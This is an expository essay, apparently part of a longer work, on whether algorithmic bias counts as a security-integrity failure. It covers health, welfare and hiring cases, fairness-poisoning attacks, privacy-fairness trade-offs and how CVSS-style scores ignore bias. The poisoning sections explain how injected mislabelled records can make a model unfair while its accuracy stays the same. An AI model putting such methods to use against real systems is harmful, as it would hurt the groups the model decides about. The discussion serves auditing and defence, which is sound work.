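Outsiders can rarely check a working model like this, because they seldom have its inputs, its training goal and records of what later happened to people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had all three for a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million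 people a year.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's doctor whether extra care would help.

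Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. In a simulation, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

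The developers had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. They generally do, but Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to treatment, discrimination and mistrust of doctors all contribute. The algorithm's cost predictions showed little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

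To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was flare-ups of chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent on their measure.

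### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam set out to avoid this kind of failure. Dutch authorities had already faced several scandals over software for detecting benefit fraud. Rotterdam, for example, suspended a model after a 2023 investigation found it biased against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how Amsterdam's attempt went.

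The city's model, Smart Check, was supposed to decide which welfare applications needed investigating. The Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, records that the model used 15 data points and that an employee would check the applications it selected. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose in advance the fairness criterion that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups.

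The first version failed that test in 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different records in training, after which Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

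In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Some of this reversal may have been chance, since only a fraction of the applicants were flagged. But the model also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions it had also measured as biased.

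A council of welfare recipients and their advocates also objected to the whole Smart Check experiment as disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. No adjustment to the model could have met this objection. They would presumably have objected just as much to a model that flagged every group equally for investigation.

### Language models that screen job applicants

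Employers who use a general-purpose language model to screen applicants take on its leanings, which differ between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models with a method that economists use on human employers. They made pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model decided whether to call each applicant in 24,024 pairs.

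The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That is somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with American companies. Of the 13 later models, the newest from April 2026, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to make models behave well may explain the reversal, but they did not test this. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair.

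Results can differ by task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 2,484 anonymous résumés, each written in 12 versions to cover two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary for each version while playing either an ordinary or a senior recruiter. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for men.

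That comparison changed more than the name. The male versions had descriptions such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior recruiter. If employers do pay women less for the same work, a lower estimate for a woman could accurately forecast her pay and still be a bad basis for an offer.

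### The case for calling bias an integrity failure

None of these cases needed an attacker, but one could argue that all of them are failures of integrity. The argument starts from the newer meaning of integrity, which is whether a system still does what it is meant to do. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) defines system integrity as the quality of a system that "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner, free from unauthorized manipulation". A health algorithm that passes over sicker patients for healthier ones performs its intended function poorly.

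The argument can also start from the data. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) says integrity guarantees that data are complete and correct as well as free from tampering. If skewed data are incomplete or incorrect, they are corrupted, and so is a model that learns from them. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* goes further, calling any bias "a structural flaw in the integrity of society's infrastructure" and suggesting that motive may not matter. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) also traces biased output to compromised integrity.

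Treating an unfair model as a failure of integrity has practical attractions. Many companies already have security staff, regular audits and procedures for reporting incidents, and a biased model would get more attention if it counted as a security incident. This view also matches how people talk, since we might well say that a rigged or lopsided test lacks integrity.

Other specialists treat bias separately from integrity. *AI Integrity* (2026) limits the term to freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, which leaves out ordinary bias. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) gives bias its own category. Anyone may define integrity broadly enough to include bias, so definitions can't settle the question. It is more useful to ask whether treating bias as an integrity failure would help anyone recognise and correct it.

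### Whose intention counts?

A model performs "as intended" only if it does what a particular person or group wanted, and in the health case there were several intentions. The developers meant to predict cost, and they succeeded. The programme was meant to help patients with complex needs, and for that purpose the algorithm failed many Black patients. Health systems also hoped to save money, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable. Whether the algorithm had integrity depends on which of these purposes we pick.

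In security, whoever controls the system normally decides what it should do. If the lender wants its model to have equal error rates and it does not, the model has failed to do what the lender intended, so its unfairness is a failure of integrity. If the lender cares only about profit, the same model works as intended. Worse, if a lender deliberately trains a model to refuse group B and an engineer secretly corrects it, then by the usual definition the engineer has violated the model's integrity and the lender has not, because only the engineer's change was unauthorised.

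A defender of the integrity view could say that the law supplies the intention, since a lender is not allowed to intend illegal discrimination. That avoids the absurd result, but the judgment that the model has failed then rests on discrimination law, and calling the failure one of integrity only identifies which department has to respond.

### Is there an adversary?

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes flaws that arise "outside the context of adversarial use", so it leaves out accidental bias. Siva Kumar and colleagues do include unintended failures, but bias is not among the six kinds they list.

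These exclusions are weaker evidence than they look. They show how specialists in attacks have divided up the work. Older security definitions do cover accidents. If a faulty disk turns a debt of £100 into £900, the record has lost its integrity even though nobody meant any harm.

But a faulty disk also differs from a biased model in that the record it corrupted was once correct. The lender can find the fault by comparing the record with a backup, which still shows £100, and can repair it by restoring the backup. The health algorithm had no earlier, unbiased version to restore. Its developers would have had to notice that cost was a poor stand-in for health and design something new. Controls that detect change, such as file fingerprints and edit logs, would not have detected the bias, because the algorithm had not changed since its developers built it.

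### Can a relation between groups be a property of an asset?

Integrity is usually a property of an asset, such as a file or a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some philosophers consider fairness comparative, so judging whether an algorithm is fair means comparing how it treats different people or groups. The lender approves 74 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, a difference that no single refusal can show.

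The comparison also depends on who applies. If group B's circumstances improved until 800 of its 1,000 applicants would repay, the lender's model would meet all three fairness criteria with no change to its parameters. Smart Check may be a real example of the reverse, since it passed the city's test on old cases but failed on new ones.

Fairness could still be a security property even though it depends on other people, because availability also depends on them. A server that works for 100 users may fail with 10,000, but availability is still a property of the service.

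The main difference between fairness and integrity is how each can be repaired. The lender could equalise its approval rates at 50 per cent by refusing another 240 applicants from group A, at least 220 of whom would have repaid. Nobody in group B would be better off. If half of a database is damaged, damaging the other half to match does not restore its integrity, but an integrity check that measured only the gap between groups would pass the lender's change.

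### Which criterion would an integrity check enforce?

A check needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. For a stored file the rule is simple, because the check only has to detect a fingerprint that doesn't match. The lender's model would pass a check on error rates but fail checks on approval rates and predictive value. Running all three would not help, because the groups repay at different rates, so any realistic model would fail at least one check and raise the alarm.

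Somebody therefore has to choose a criterion before anyone can test for integrity, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The hiring studies add another criterion, that the same application should get the same answer under a different name. A model could pass that test and still approve groups at different rates if their applications differ in other ways.

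The defender can reasonably reply that confidentiality already depends on someone choosing a policy on who may see a file. Fairness could work the same way, with the organisation choosing a criterion and the security team checking that the model meets it. Amsterdam did roughly this, and its check worked well enough that the city stopped the project.

The comparison holds for monitoring a model against a fairness criterion, but not for choosing the criterion. Once an organisation has committed to a criterion, a model that drifts from it is not performing as intended, and it does no harm to call that a loss of integrity. But people who complain about an unfair model are often complaining about the criterion. ProPublica, for example, did not accuse Northpointe of missing its own target. A definition of integrity that takes the controller's policy as given does not cover that kind of complaint.

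### Wrong records and accurate ones

The integrity view is strongest when the unfairness comes from false data. Suppose 500 of the lender's 1,000 past customers from group B repaid, but a fault in an import program marked 100 of them as defaulters. The model would learn that 40 per cent of the group repays instead of 50, and would refuse people it should have approved. The records are incorrect, so they lack integrity in the ISO sense of accuracy. If a clerk had changed them out of spite, or an attacker had changed them to make the model unfair, they would also lack integrity in the classical sense. In all these cases, the lender can use the usual remedies of checking the records against the bank statements, correcting them and training the model again.

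Amsterdam's training data could have had a subtler version of this fault. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned about using past investigations. As the Pulitzer Center reports, if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that this group commits more fraud. Labels based on those mistakes would be inaccurate, so the ISO definition would again apply. But authorised staff would have entered them in the normal way, and there would be no correct copy to compare them with. The city could find the errors only by reinvestigating old cases.

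Missing outcomes are harder to classify. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records contain little evidence about the kinds of applicant it has always refused. Each record may be correct, and the lender may have every record that ever existed. The data are incomplete only compared with what the lender would have recorded if it had made different decisions.

Even that description does not fit the health case. The insurance claims could all have been accurate and complete, because less money really had been spent on Black patients' care. Neither cleaning the data nor forecasting cost more accurately would have removed the bias. Likewise, if the lender found the import fault and corrected all 100 records, its model would again approve 74 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B.

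## How do attacks and defences affect fairness and privacy?

An attacker who poisons a model's training data can pick records that make the model much less fair while leaving it just as accurate overall.

### Poisoning that leaves accuracy alone

Suppose an attacker can add fabricated customers to the lender's training data, and that the data include each customer's group or facts that go with it, such as an address. The attacker finds customers from group B who repaid but only just cleared the model's cut-off, and adds near-copies of them marked as defaulters. For group A the attacker does the opposite, adding near-copies of borderline defaulters marked as having repaid. After retraining, the model is stricter with group B and more lenient with group A. With 1,000 new applicants from each group, the result might look like this:

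| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, and would repay | 720 | 760 | 450 | 410 |
| Approved, but would default | 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 74% | 82% | 50% | 42% |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model still gets 90 per cent of its decisions right, and the lender still makes 1,240 loans, of which 70 go bad. But the lender now refuses 18 per cent of the people in group B who would repay, up from 10 per cent, and only 5 per cent of those in group A. The totals stay the same because the model rejects 40 more people who would default and 40 more who would repay in group B, and accepts 40 more of each in group A.

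The lender would not detect this attack by monitoring accuracy, either overall or for each group, because accuracy stays at 90 per cent in both groups. To detect it, the lender would have to compare the groups' approval rates, or count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, were the first to work out how to search for false training records that make a model less fair. They start with a genuine record and give it the wrong label. They then calculate how small changes to its details would alter the trained model, and so the gap between groups, and repeatedly make the change that widens the gap most. On the COMPAS data about defendants in Florida, this made models less fair with a smaller effect on accuracy. An attacker with no access to the real model could use a substitute, but once the false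 records passed about 20 per cent, that version became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy enough to reveal the attack. An ordinary poisoning attack, which aims only to cause errors, affected fairness much less.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) introduced the near-copy method, which they call an anchoring attack, in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. They suggest that some attackers might profit from biased loan decisions, and that others might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

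In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) reran the anchoring attack on the COMPAS data, adding as many false records as there were genuine ones, and compared predictions for men and women. The version that did least damage to accuracy reduced the accuracy of a simple model that adds up weighted facts by only 0.3 percentage points, but it widened the gap between men and women in favourable predictions by 15.5 points and the largest gap in their error rates by 33.6 points. A version chosen to do the most harm to fairness widened those gaps by 60.8 and 66.5 points, but reduced accuracy by 13.4 points. Both versions made a decision tree's predictions slightly fairer.

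Few attackers could double the size of a lender's dataset, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Chan and Tong's own attack works on more kinds of model and widens the gaps further. With the same number of false records, it also lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 points. Even a careless lender would usually notice such a drop, although Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy.

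Several organisations can train a model together by sharing changes to its parameters instead of their records, but sometimes one of them is the attacker. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack on such a project that increased the disparity between groups by up to 90 per cent. An earlier defence failed to contain it. The paper proposes a way of combining the contributions that limits any one participant's influence.

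Fairness poisoning fits poorly with NIST's definition of integrity, under which an attack violates integrity only if it makes the system misperform against its intended objectives. If the lender's only objective was accurate decisions, the poisoned model in the table has not misperformed. The classical definition fits this case better because the unauthorised records count as a breach regardless of their effect on accuracy.

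### Robust for cars, less so for cats

Defences can be unfair too. The usual defence against evasion is adversarial training. For each training record, the program first looks for the small change r that would raise the model's error most, and then trains on the altered record. It therefore tries to make this average small:

(1/n) × Σ max L(f(xᵢ + r; θ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over every r such that ‖r‖ ≤ b

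Here n is the number of records, and b is the largest change that the model should withstand.

In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Han Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The trained model recognised 93 per cent of cars but only 65 per cent of cats in unaltered photographs. When they attacked it, the figures fell to 67 and 17 per cent. A shortage of cat photographs did not cause the gap, because each class had the same number of training photographs. Ordinary training did not produce such a gap on unaltered photographs.

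A more likely cause is that cats are hard to tell from other animals. Adversarial training requires a margin of b around every picture. Where two classes lie closer together than that, the model must get some pictures wrong, and the average error is lowest when those are the hard ones. Xu and colleagues proved that adversarial training can have this effect in a simplified problem with two classes, one more varied than the other. They also reduced the gap in practice by giving more weight during training to the classes on which the model did poorly.

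This is only indirect evidence about people, because cars and cats are not social groups. But suppose a phone's face lock resisted 67 per cent of attempts to impersonate users in one group and 17 per cent in another. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the average, and users in the second group would not know how much less protected they were.

### Whose records leak most

Membership inference also works better against some people than others. *Disparate Vulnerability* (Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attack can look no better than guessing across a whole dataset while some subgroups remain vulnerable. For example, if an attack is right 70 per cent of the time for 2 per cent of the lender's customers, and 50 per cent of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 50.4 per cent.

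In the published version, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2022) found significant evidence of such differences in realistic settings. They also worked out that a model can prevent these attacks altogether only if its outputs follow the same distribution on old and new records. Equal accuracy on both is not enough. To protect every group, the distributions must match within each group. They also warn that simply running existing attacks on each group can exaggerate the differences.

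Small groups tend to be the most exposed to privacy attacks. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* that explains why. Removing one person's record from a group of n people changes the model's score for that person by an amount proportional to 1/n, so one record in a group of 100 matters about 50 times as much as one in a group of 5,000. The approximation assumes that the model learns about each group more or less separately, which is only roughly true of real models. Still, when the researchers attacked models trained on six real datasets, including credit, court and medical records, the smallest groups consistently faced the highest risk.

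*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) measured the difference in privacy between minority and majority groups by planting a single record in a set of coloured digits. The audit's lower bound on the model's ε was 1.145 when the record belonged to a minority group and 0.043 when it belonged to a majority group. An ε of 1.145 allows a membership inference attacker a true positive rate of at most about 3.1 times the false positive rate, while an ε of 0.043 allows barely more than guessing. The paper also proposes a defence that removes easily memorised records before training. This defence removed more records from minority groups and made the model less accurate for those groups. The paper argues that any method of reducing memorisation will tend to do the same, because minority records are the ones that models memorise.

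Attribute inference can also perform poorly overall and still succeed against a few vulnerable groups, which is why Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz call the attack "particularly deceptive" in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*.

### What differential privacy costs small groups

Differential privacy gives every record the same guarantee, but it can reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups in the data than for others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models to read handwritten digits, using about 6,000 examples of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8. An ordinary model read 97 per cent of 8s and 99 per cent of 2s correctly. A model trained with differential privacy, at an ε of 6.23, read 98 per cent of 2s correctly but only 77 per cent of 8s.

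The researchers traced the loss of accuracy on 8s to the two steps of private training, which are limiting each record's influence and adding noise. Each batch of 256 pictures contained only two or three 8s. The model was bad at reading them, so each one produced a large correction. Late in training, the average correction for an 8 still had a size of 110, but corrections were cut to a limit of 1. What remained was about as large as the noise. With either step alone, the model still read 93 per cent of 8s correctly, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

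This would barely change overall accuracy. If 8s were as rare in the pictures people later submitted as in the training data, a 20-point drop in accuracy on them would lower overall accuracy by about 0.2 points.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in data about people. When they trained a model to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, differential privacy reduced its accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. Group size did not fully explain the pattern, though, because a model trained with differential privacy on wildlife photographs still did well on reptiles, which were fairly rare.

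In later work, Suleymanov and colleagues applied differential privacy to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On a bank's marketing records, accuracy fell by 35 to 40 points for customers with a favourable outcome, both under and over 25, and rose slightly for everyone else. In that case, the loss of accuracy depended much more on customers' outcomes than on their age. The private models also tended to score better on fairness measures, often because accuracy had fallen so far that less of a gap remained.

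*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) studied programs that produce artificial records that imitate real ones. Differential privacy had no visible effect on disparity in one simple method, but strong privacy disadvantaged the minority group in methods that model each group separately.

Some changes to differentially private training can make it less unfair. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) lets the limit on each record's influence vary during training but never fall below a set minimum, so that large corrections are not cut to almost nothing. This significantly improved accuracy for the class on which the model performed worst.

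Developers can also train a model for both privacy and fairness. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces an earlier experiment on a standard dataset about income. An ordinary neural network was 84.1 per cent accurate, with a gap of 13.1 percentage points between groups in how often it made favourable predictions. A network trained for both privacy and fairness, with a very strict ε of 0.1, was 83.0 per cent accurate, with a gap of 4.8 points. A simpler kind of model lost more accuracy, falling from 83.8 to 74.9 per cent, though its gap almost vanished.

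### When fairness constraints leak

Making a model fairer can also weaken privacy. A lender can train a model to equalise error rates between groups, and Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how this constraint affects membership inference. On one dataset, of 16,672 law students, a decision tree trained without the constraint performed worst on white students with an unfavourable outcome, who made up 2.7 per cent of the data.

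| | Ordinary model | With equal error rates required |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on this subgroup's training records | 43.4% | 54.3% |
| Accuracy on new records from this subgroup | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Membership attack's accuracy, this subgroup | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Membership attack's accuracy, largest subgroup | 51.0% | 51.5% |

The constraint applied to errors on the training records, and the easiest way for the model to reduce errors for a small, difficult subgroup was to memorise more of that subgroup's records. Accuracy for these students rose by 11 points on the training records but by only one point on new ones, so future students like them gained almost nothing. It also became considerably easier to identify which of these students were in the training data.

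This happens only if the model has enough capacity to memorise its training data. When Chang and Shokri allowed only small trees, the attack's accuracy on the same subgroup rose only from 56.1 to 58.3 per cent. They also tried a method that adjusts the model's decisions after training. On artificial data, this lowered the attack's accuracy on the most exposed subgroup from 63.9 to 55 per cent. But it equalised the error rates by cutting the model's accuracy on another subgroup's training records from 85.6 to 48.4 per cent.

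Chang and Shokri's conclusion that fairness reduces privacy now looks too general. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five ways of making models fairer and found that leakage sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A constraint of the kind Chang and Shokri used did badly on single decision trees and neural networks, but it generally reduced leakage the most in random forests. None of the methods changed overall accuracy by more than about 3 points, though accuracy for individual subgroups changed by as much as 33 points.

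### Which trade-offs are proved?

Vassilev and colleagues warn in the NIST taxonomy that it may not be possible to maximise accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy at once, so an organisation has to decide which matter most for its system. "May not" seems about right, because only some of these conflicts are mathematically unavoidable.

Cummings, Gupta and colleagues proved in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (2019) that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates. When δ is 0, a private training procedure that has any chance of producing a particular model from one dataset must have some chance of producing it from every other dataset of that size, since otherwise the result would reveal which dataset it used. A model with equal error rates on one dataset will have unequal ones on some other dataset, unless it ignores the applicants' details. So no useful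 private procedure can guarantee exact equality. The conflict largely disappears if a small gap is acceptable, and Cummings and colleagues also proved that a procedure can be private, accurate and approximately fair with high probability.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* states a broader limit, in which unfairness towards a minority is at least proportional to 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the number of records and p is the minority's share of them. The minimum unfairness is therefore five times as high for a group that makes up 2 per cent of the data as for one that makes up half. This limit can only hold for models that also have to be useful, because a lending model that refused every applicant would treat the groups identically and reveal nothing about its training data.

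Chan and Tong proved that an attacker with enough false records of the right kind can make a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each fact as separate evidence, approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The proof sets no limit on how many false records the attacker may need.

Researchers have repeatedly seen differential privacy reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, and fairness constraints make models leak information. Nobody has proved that either must happen, and researchers have also found models and methods that avoid these effects.

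### What a security review would have to measure

A review that reports one accuracy figure and one success rate for each attack could miss every effect described here. To find them, the reviewer would need several measurements for each group:

- **Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, counted separately.** Comparing them before and after each retraining could reveal fairness poisoning.
- **The share of inputs that an evasion attack can change from right to wrong.** This shows whether a defence protects some groups less than others.
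- **The true positive rate of membership inference at a low false positive rate.** The reviewer should try several attacks, because *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks identify different records.
- **Accuracy on new records, with and without each defence.** This would reveal what differential privacy costs a group, and whether a fairness constraint has helped anyone outside the training data.

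Error rates are hardest to measure for small groups. If a model has a true error rate of 10 per cent and the reviewer has 50 test records from a group, chance alone can easily move the measured rate by 8 points in either direction. With 5,000 records, the margin is about 0.8 points. A reviewer cannot observe a false positive rate of 1 per cent among 50 people, because a single false positive would already be 2 per cent.

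The reviewer also has to know which group each person belongs to. A lender that doesn't record its customers' ethnicity would have to ask for or guess it, and would then hold more sensitive data about the people whose records are most likely to leak.

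## Which harms do vulnerability scores, bug bounties and AI laws leave out?

Suppose a reviewer takes all those measurements and finds that a lending model treats one group badly. The reviewer then needs to report it to someone who will act on it. There is a well-established process for ordinary software flaws, in which the finder tells the maker, the maker gives the flaw a severity score and repairs it, and the finder may collect a reward, known as a bug bounty. Security specialists designed that process for breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a report of unfairness sent through it often doesn't reach anyone who will act on it.

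### A severity score with three kinds of harm

The usual severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an American non-profit organisation that supports security teams around the world, owns and manages it. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, an analyst first judges how easy the flaw is to exploit. The analyst then judges how much confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) an attacker could destroy. Each of the three gets 0 for "none", 0.22 for "low" or 0.56 for "high", and the formula combines them:

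impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Each bracket is the part of a property that survives the attack. If all three losses are high, the impact is 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.91. When the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, the score is

6.42 × impact + 8.22 × (reach × complexity × privileges × interaction)

with a maximum of 10, and the analyst rounds up to one decimal place. The four numbers in the second bracket are larger when the attack is easier. For instance, "reach" is 0.85 if an attacker can strike over the internet and 0.2 if they have to touch the machine.

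The lender's model approves 74 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, but nobody reads, alters or blocks anything, so C, I and A are all 0 and the impact is 1 − 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. The second half of the formula could still add as many as 3.9 points, but NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* confirms that the score is 0.0 whenever the impact is zero.

The number of people harmed does not affect a CVSS score. FIRST lists the number of customers, financial losses and threats to life among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. The health algorithm that passed over sicker Black patients would have scored 0.0 whether hospitals used it on 200 people or 200 million. In practice, nobody would have scored it, because there was no attacker and CVSS rates what an attacker can achieve.

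Bias would score zero for integrity, because the "low" and "high" levels both describe an attacker who can modify data or files. FIRST does define integrity broadly, as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", but the levels are narrower than the definition. On this reading, evasion would also score zero, because an applicant who fools the model changes only their own application.

### Scoring a membership-inference flaw

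CVSS can score membership inference, since a stranger who learns that someone borrowed money has breached confidentiality. Suppose that the attacker works over the internet (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), it needs an ordinary customer account (0.62), and nobody else has to click on anything (0.85). If the loss of confidentiality is low, the impact is 0.22:

6.42 × 0.22 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.41 + 2.84 = 4.25

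That rounds up to 4.3, which is "medium". Every input is a judgment, though, and reasonable analysts could disagree about three of them:

| What the analyst assumes | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.3 | Medium |
| The attacker needs no account | 5.3 | Medium |
| The attack is complex | 3.1 | Low |
| The loss of confidentiality is high | 6.5 | Medium |
| The loss is high and the attacker needs no account | 7.5 | High |

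The lender lets strangers apply, so "no account" may be the better description. But FIRST treats an attack as complex if it takes "some measurable amount of effort in preparation or execution", and an attack that requires training dozens of shadow models certainly meets that definition.

The choice between a low and a high loss matters most, and the definitions base it on harm to the component rather than to the people in the data. A loss is low if it causes no direct, serious loss "to the impacted component". If a neighbour learned from a hospital's model that someone was a patient there, the loss would be rated low because it does little harm to the model, even if it seriously harms the patient.

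Version 3.1 partly makes up for this with an optional adjustment for whoever runs the system. A hospital can declare that a loss of confidentiality would be catastrophic for it or for people such as its customers, which multiplies C by 1.5 and raises the score from 4.3 to 5.0. A lender concerned about fairness can't raise the score of an unfair outcome this way, because the impact value being multiplied is zero.

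The poisoning attack that made the lender's model discriminate against group B does get a score, because the attacker tampered with the training data. But the score doesn't reflect the discrimination. With the same ease of attack, it would be 4.3 for a low loss of integrity or 6.5 for a high one, whether the false records made the model unfair or just erratic.

These omissions are not errors in CVSS, because FIRST, which owns it, never offered it as a complete account of harm. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and FIRST expects organisations to weigh other factors before deciding what to repair. The omissions become a problem when organisations decide by the score alone. For example, a company that handles card payments generally fails its external security scan over any flaw that scores 4.0 or more. Under a rule like that, the company must deal with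 the membership-inference flaw if it scores 4.3, may ignore it if it scores 3.1, and never has to deal with a biased model.

### What newer scores change

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the formula with expert judgment. Specialists ranked 270 groups of similar flaws by severity, and an analyst now looks up a flaw's group and adjusts the score slightly within it. The analyst still rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but does so twice, once for the system with the flaw and once for other systems that the attack reaches. FIRST's calculator still returns 0 if all six ratings are "none".

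Version 4.0 also lets an organisation record a threat to human safety, which raises the score it calculates for its own use. The threat counts only if a loss of integrity or availability could predictably cause a major injury or worse. A hospital could use this setting if someone poisoned the health algorithm so that very sick patients missed treatment, but not for the bias the algorithm already had, because that bias did not come from exploiting a flaw. A refused loan would not count either, because it isn't an injury in this sense.

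The OWASP project, a non-profit community that publishes widely used security guidance, is developing a score for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features that make an agent more dangerous when something goes wrong. These features include acting without human approval, controlling powerful tools, remembering past sessions and modifying itself. T depends on whether attackers already use the flaw, and M falls from 1 to 0.67 if the organisation has strong safeguards. In OWASP's main example, an attacker tells an agent with code-writing tools to infect a company's internal systems, and the score rises from 9.4 to 9.9.

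None of the ten features concerns fairness. Suppose an agent that approves loans by itself has an F of 5, and someone reports that it is biased. With OWASP's default values of 0.97 for T and 1 for M, the formula turns a CVSS score of 0 into 4.9. But any other flaw in the agent with a CVSS score of 0 would also get 4.9, because the added points depend on the agent's capabilities rather than on any harm it has done. OWASP presumably did not intend the formula for findings with no security impact. The website Starlog describes another AIVSS design that has a factor for "ethical implications", covering bias, transparency and accountability.

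*CORTEX* (2025) starts from past incidents rather than security properties. It sorts more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, into 29 groups of vulnerability, and its scores include both likelihood and impact. An incident doesn't need an attacker, so bias can count as one. However, the database contains only harms that someone noticed, and patients could not have known that an algorithm was ranking them by cost.

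Companies are also writing rating scales for specific risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted one that rates jailbreaks by how much they help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### What companies pay people to find

Microsoft extended its severity ratings to AI systems in August 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. It rates reports as critical, important, moderate or low to decide which to handle first. If the lender's model were a Microsoft product, its problems would rate roughly as shown below. The CVSS 3.1 scores assume that all the attacks are equally easy to carry out, and that copying and poisoning have a high impact.

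| Problem | CVSS 3.1 | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger learns who has borrowed money | 4.3 | Moderate |
| A stranger copies the confidential model | 6.5 | Critical |
| A stranger poisons the data to make the model refuse more of group B | 6.5 | Critical |
| The model was unfair to group B from the start | 0.0 | No category |
| The lender advertises costly loans to people who miss a payment | 0.0 | No category |

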